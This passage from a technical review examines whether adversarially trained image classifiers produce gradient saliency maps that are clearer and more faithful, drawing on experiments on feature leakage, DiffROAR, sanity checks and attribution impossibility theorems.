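Three of the targets have the form rᵢ − x, which points from the image x to a representative rᵢ of class i. The three representatives are one arbitrary training image from the class, the class mean, and the image from the class nearest to x. The fourth target is the difference between a diffusion model's density gradients with and without the class label. By Bayes' rule this difference is ∇ log p(i | x), so it approximates the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier on slightly noisy images.

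Suppose alignment with the class mean rᵢ is perfect, with ∇fᵢ(x) = rᵢ − x everywhere. Then fᵢ(x) is −½‖x − rᵢ‖² plus a constant. If the constants are equal across classes, the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean, and its boundaries lie halfway between the means. Training enforces the direction only approximately and only at training images, but this ideal case shows how using the class mean as a target can move the boundary away from the data.

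The effect appears in a ReLU network with 32 hidden units trained on six clusters along a straight line in the plane, with alternating classes. Neighbouring cluster centres were about 45 apart, so a boundary midway between them would be about 22 from each. Under PGD attacks of size 15, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, while the network trained with nearest-neighbour targets kept 75.5%. The ordinary network's boundary ran close to the line of data. The nearest-neighbour targets point along this line, so training on them aligned the gradient with it.

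The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
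| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four targets gave considerable robustness. The diffusion target nearly matched ℓ2 adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5 and did better at ε = 1, with 30.43% accuracy compared with 18.81%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target reached 65.96% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

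These results are good evidence that the link works in both directions, but the useful property may be broader than resemblance to what people see. One arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the class mean and better than the nearest neighbour, so a consistent direction for each class may be enough for much of the effect. The cosine penalty also does not constrain gradient length, so the networks may have become robust partly because their gradients became shorter relative to their score differences. Ganz and colleagues found that better-aligned networks are more robust, but they judged alignment by looking at images produced by large targeted attacks and did not measure it numerically.

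In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) perturb each training image against its saliency map, or against a bounding box or object mask used as a crude map, instead of computing an attack. This improved robustness on four datasets, and finer maps helped more. However, the network still trains on perturbed images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of aligned gradients from that of a less computationally intensive form of adversarial training.

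### Inputs that a network classifies with confidence

The experiments on off-manifold robustness perturb real images slightly, while *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines inputs much farther from the data. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. It samples this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability reaches that threshold.

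The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, it is

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in all directions of a CIFAR-10 image. Real images of one class have a ratio of about 10. The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks tested, and it fell steadily as robust accuracy rose.

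Most samples looked like noise, even those from a network with 43% accuracy under attack, whose classes had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. Recognisable animals appeared only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, for example, the horse, dog and deer classes produced recognisable samples and had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A robust network's gradient can therefore look clear when computed at a photograph, even if following the gradient from a noise image produces only more noise.

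The paper proposes that high dimension causes adversarial examples, since a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image. The sampling method weakens this inference. The samples start as uniform noise, which varies equally in all directions. A fragile network reaches the threshold after a very small change, so its samples stay close to that noise. More robust networks require larger changes, so the gradient can impose more structure. The ratio and the distance travelled are therefore not independent measurements. The paper still shows that a standard network has images it confidently classifies as cats close to almost any noise image.

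Low dimension is also in tension with off-manifold robustness. If a classifier were insensitive to every off-manifold direction, adding any amount of off-manifold noise to a confident example would not lower its confidence, so the set of confident inputs would extend without limit in those directions. That set stays small only if the network's confidence is low far from realistic images. A network can meet both requirements by being insensitive to small steps off the manifold and sensitive to large ones, but a gradient measured at a real image describes only the small steps.

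## Whether a sharper map shows what the model uses

People look at attribution maps to learn how a network reaches its decisions. The argument that robust training helps them do so has four premises:

1. Adversarially trained networks have clearer gradient maps than standard networks.
2. A clear map gives high scores to the parts of the image that identify the object.
3. The network's output depends on those parts more than on the rest of the image.
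4. The network with the clear map is the one whose decisions people want to explain.

The localisation results support the first two premises for maps that use the input gradient, but they do not support the third, which is about faithfulness. The fourth premise fails whenever someone trains a robust network only to better understand what a standard network does.

### Clear maps that barely depend on the network

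People readily accept a map that resembles the image. In the 65-person study by Bhusal and colleagues, clearer maps raised trust in the classification, but the study did not test whether the maps were accurate.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests of attribution methods that do not rely on how a map looks to a person. One replaces the learned weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a method gives the same map after either change, the map cannot explain what the original network learned.

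The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, failed because its clean maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

The signs of integrated gradients and gradient × input scores lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The outline comes from multiplying by the input, which keeps an MNIST digit visible against its zero background even if the gradient is pure noise.

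The plain gradient can also show edges even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a ReLU network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds nine units, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the units that are on. In a flat area the nine units are all on or all off, so the gradient is uniform, but at an edge only some are on, so the gradient changes and traces an outline.

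*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a randomisation test depends on the data. It used tasks with several objects per image, only one of which determines the label, and on these tasks guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still depend on the network when applied to other data.

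Since the plain gradient passes the test, the clear maps of robust networks probably have a different cause from those of guided backpropagation. But passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Those weights need not affect any decision, because, as Srinivas and Fleuret argue, adding the same function to every class score can change the gradient without changing which class scores highest.

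### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more for prediction. They first compute a saliency map for every training and test image and rank the pixels by absolute gradient. They then keep only the top k% of pixels in each image, set the rest to zero, train a new network of the same architecture on these images and measure its test accuracy. After doing the same with the bottom k%, they compute

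DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the low-ranked pixels are more useful for classification than the high-ranked ones. Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen partly blank images may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

| Data | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
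|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | Positive | Positive, 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | No better than random at most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet, 10 broad classes | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

Three other convolutional architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10. At k = 20%, the standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and the adversarially trained versions about 15. Ranking by loss gradients led to the same conclusions, as did replacing removed pixels with noise instead of zeros.

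In Shah and colleagues' experiments, stronger training attacks raised the DiffROAR score on all four datasets. Gong, Dou and Farnia found the reverse on Imagenette, where the weakest ℓ∞ attack gave the best score. Their larger attacks changed pixels by 5% and 10% of the brightness range, compared with at most 3% for Shah and colleagues' ResNets, so the score may rise with attack strength and then fall.

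DiffROAR measures how useful the highlighted pixels are to a new network, which is not quite the same as how much the original network used them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume both networks learn the same features. An edge detector might score well, since outlines help a new network recognise objects. Srinivas and Fleuret also found that maps from one network can rank pixels well for another.

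The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, a problem that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) credits to earlier work. If a robust network's map traces the object, the remaining pixels form its outline, and a new network could learn from the outline alone. The outline cannot easily explain why the robust fully connected networks still had positive scores at k = 50%, where the top-ranked and bottom-ranked halves of the pixels share the same outline.

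### A block that carries no information

Shah and colleagues avoided relying on a second network by building a dataset in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two 28 by 28 blocks in random order. The signal block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block holds the same pattern of lines in every image.

Standard and adversarially trained networks all reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. But the saliency maps of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The result was the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, also highlighted the null block in standard networks.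 In adversarially trained networks, only LRP on a ResNet-18 did so.

The map for one image highlights places where other images have their informative features, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. To test this explanation, they put the digit in the top block of every image. Standard networks trained on these images had maps that highlighted only the digit, as the explanation predicts.

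Later work disputes that robustness is enough to remove leakage. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) measured leakage with integrated gradients, on the grounds that the plain gradient is unreliable where the network saturates. Softplus activations and a penalty on second derivatives failed to suppress leakage, and the paper concludes that adversarial robustness is not sufficient. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found that a robust regulariser based on integrated gradients reduced leakage only slightly and lowered accuracy considerably. Correcting the network with a single cleaned example worked better. These regularisers differ from the PGD training that Shah and colleagues used. The measure also matters, because integrated gradients includes responses along the whole path from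 the baseline, which a gradient at the image can miss.

### How leakage arises in a one-layer network

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the data. Each input has d blocks of numbers. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains y·u plus noise, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1. The other blocks contain only noise of length at most η.

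The theorem covers ReLU networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer and requires η < 1/(10d). It relies on Chizat and Bach's result that if gradient descent on the logistic loss converges for such a network, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest score in favour of the correct label as large as possible for weights of a fixed size. Shah and colleagues show that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, at every input, has the same non-zero length on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. The gradient therefore separates the blocks that can be informative from those that never are, but it does not identify the informative block in a given input. The theorem does not prove that training converges or that it finds this particular classifier.

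The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Every input has +1 or −1 in one of the first five features and zeros elsewhere. The classifier in the proof depends only on the sum of the first five features, and the sign of the sum gives the label, so its gradient is equal on all five, although four of them are zero in any given input. Standard training favours the sum because using one pair of units for all five features gives a larger margin than using a separate pair for each.

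An ℓ∞ attack can exploit this sharing by shifting all five features by ε against the label, which reduces a sum of 1 to 1 − 5ε. The predicted label changes once ε exceeds 0.2. With ε = 0.35, which Shah and colleagues used in training, the sum falls to −0.75.

A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring small values. Suppose each feature has its own pair of units, which respond only if the feature's absolute value exceeds 0.5. The attack leaves 0.65 in the informative position and at most 0.35 in the others, so it cannot turn off the informative feature's unit or turn on the rest. On the original input, only the informative feature's unit is on, so the gradient is zero for all other features, which eliminates the leakage. In experiments with 10,000 hidden units, the standard network's map weighted all five features equally, while the adversarially trained network's map highlighted only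 the informative one.

Shah and colleagues could not derive the max-margin classifier for adversarial training. They conjecture that, for ε close to 0.5, it has separate units of this kind with a threshold of 1/3. They prove only that such a classifier's gradient is confined to the informative feature. The conjecture cannot be right as stated for ten features. With ε = 0.45, the attack leaves 0.55 in the informative position and −0.45 in the other four. The score is proportional to (3·0.55 − 1) − 4·(3·0.45 − 1) = −0.75, so the classifier predicts the wrong label. A threshold of 0.5 avoids this error for every ε below 0.5 and still confines the gradient to the informative feature.

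The other positions can still affect the label even when there is no leakage. In the classifier with threshold 0.5, an input with 1 in the first position changes label if the second feature falls below −1, but the saliency map gives the second feature a score of zero. That score is accurate for small changes, because adversarial training makes the network insensitive to small changes in those positions.

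### Evidence for a label and ways to change it

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in the null block reflect what would happen if digit-like strokes appeared there, so the standard network's map of BlockMNIST is not exactly wrong either. They object that users will take these scores to mean that the lines already in the block influenced the decision.

Even in a linear classifier, the feature that produced the score can differ from the one that most easily changes the label. For f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x2 at the input (3, 0), the whole score of 3 comes from the first feature. But the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−0.6, −1.2), which changes the second feature twice as much. The gradient (1, 2) also ranks the second feature higher, which is correct for finding the smallest change that reaches the boundary but incorrect for explaining where the score came from.

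The best defence of gradient maps in robust networks is that they show how much each feature changes in the smallest ℓ2 perturbation needed to reach the nearest boundary. The map is exact when the gradient equals the normal of that boundary, and approximate when the gradient is only close to it.

In the ten-feature example, robustness also makes the two rankings agree. The smallest change that brings the standard classifier's score to zero lowers all five features by 0.2. For the classifier with threshold 0.5, the smallest change lowers only the informative feature, by 0.5, so the feature that supports the label is also the easiest to attack.

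### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods cannot be used to reliably answer even simple questions about a model's behavior near an input. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property introduced with integrated gradients, except that the baseline can be a set of inputs over which the output is averaged. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

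Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways a model responds to a feature within δ of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside this interval, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can beat random guessing in the worst case. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution.

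Two functions of one feature are enough to see why:

f₁(x) = 2 + |x − 0.5| and f₂(x) = 2 − |x − 0.5|.

With a baseline of 0, f₁ and f₂ both have an attribution of zero at x = 1, because each has the same value at 0 and at 1. But their gradients at x = 1 differ: f₁ has a gradient of 1 and f₂ has a gradient of −1.

These two functions also show that robustness is not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Both are 1-Lipschitz, and neither changes sign within 1.5 of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise point out that their theorem still holds if every model in the class is Lipschitz.

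It would help if the gradient were nearly constant from the input to the baseline, because integrated gradients would then agree with the local slope. Adversarial training makes networks more linear near their inputs, but not necessarily as far away as the baseline. On ImageNet, a black baseline is typically more than 100 units from the image in ℓ2 distance, while the perturbations used in training have an ℓ2 norm of about 3. The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero, because their gradient is constant along the whole path. It also doesn't apply to BIG, which picks a new baseline for each model, because the theorem requires the baseline to be fixed before the model is chosen.

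Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. They use the same limit δ on the size of the change for a whole class of models, which is too strong for ReLU networks. However small δ is, some network has a unit that turns on at a distance of δ/2 from the input, so the network's gradient at the input can be zero even though its output changes sharply within δ. The guarantee holds if no model in the class has a region border within δ of the input. The regulariser of Croce and colleagues pushes these borders away, and so widens the range over which the gradient is reliable.

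They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets but was also close to guessing on the three image datasets. These networks had ordinary training. Repeating the test on adversarially trained networks would show whether their steadier gradients better predict the effect of such changes, and it would not require retraining on damaged images.

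Two other impossibility results concern correlated features, which include neighbouring pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it recommends scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a machine-checked proof in Lean, that when equally good models rely on different members of a correlated pair, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same for all of them and still decide which feature comes first. Adversarial training does not remove this difficulty. If two features are identical, training against an ℓ∞ attack penalises the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) equally, and training against an ℓ2 attack favours (0.5, 0.5), which ties the two features.

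### Faithfulness tests since 2025

Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and fills the gaps with plausible values instead of black. The score measures how quickly accuracy falls, so a higher score is better. Each cell lists the values for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with feature-map smoothing, in that order.

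| Data | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training made the plain gradient's maps much sparser but no more faithful. Integrated gradients improved on the other two datasets, but some of the improvement may be due to the networks, since one network can lose accuracy faster than another regardless of the order in which input features are removed. Subtracting each network's score for a random removal order would correct for this.

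*Smaller is Better* (2025) found the opposite combination in a ResNet trained on traffic signs. The adversarially trained network's maps looked noisy, but removing the top-ranked pixels lowered its accuracy faster than the other networks' until about half the pixels were gone. The standard network's accuracy hardly changed.

These scores also depend on how the test is set up. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the removed patches and the values that replace them among the choices that affect the result. Whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true class also matters. The plain gradient's scores under ordinary and adversarial training differ by 0.03 or less, so such choices could reverse which scores better.

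### A different network

Even a perfectly faithful map of a robust network explains only that network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared integrated-gradients maps for standard and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet-121. The standard version's attribution scores were spread over texture and fine detail, while the robust version's were concentrated on meaningful parts of the object. The paper attributes this difference to adversarial training changing what a network learns. If so, the clearer map is evidence that the robust network works differently from the standard one.

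The standard and adversarially trained networks also often disagree about the label. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, MobileNet-v2 was 71.88% accurate with standard training and 50.40% accurate with adversarial training. The two versions must therefore label at least 21% of the images differently, and for those images the robust network's map explains a decision that the standard network did not make. Even when the labels agree, the reasons may differ, as with the two linear classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues. SmoothGrad has a milder form of the same problem because it explains an averaged score.

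The objection doesn't apply to anyone who uses the robust network itself to make the decisions, but robust networks are usually less accurate. Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of DenseNet-161, the most accurate standard network in that comparison, from 77.14% to 66.12%. Training ResNet-50 on a mix of ordinary and adversarial images avoided this drop in accuracy, and its gradient maps were still less noisy than after ordinary training.
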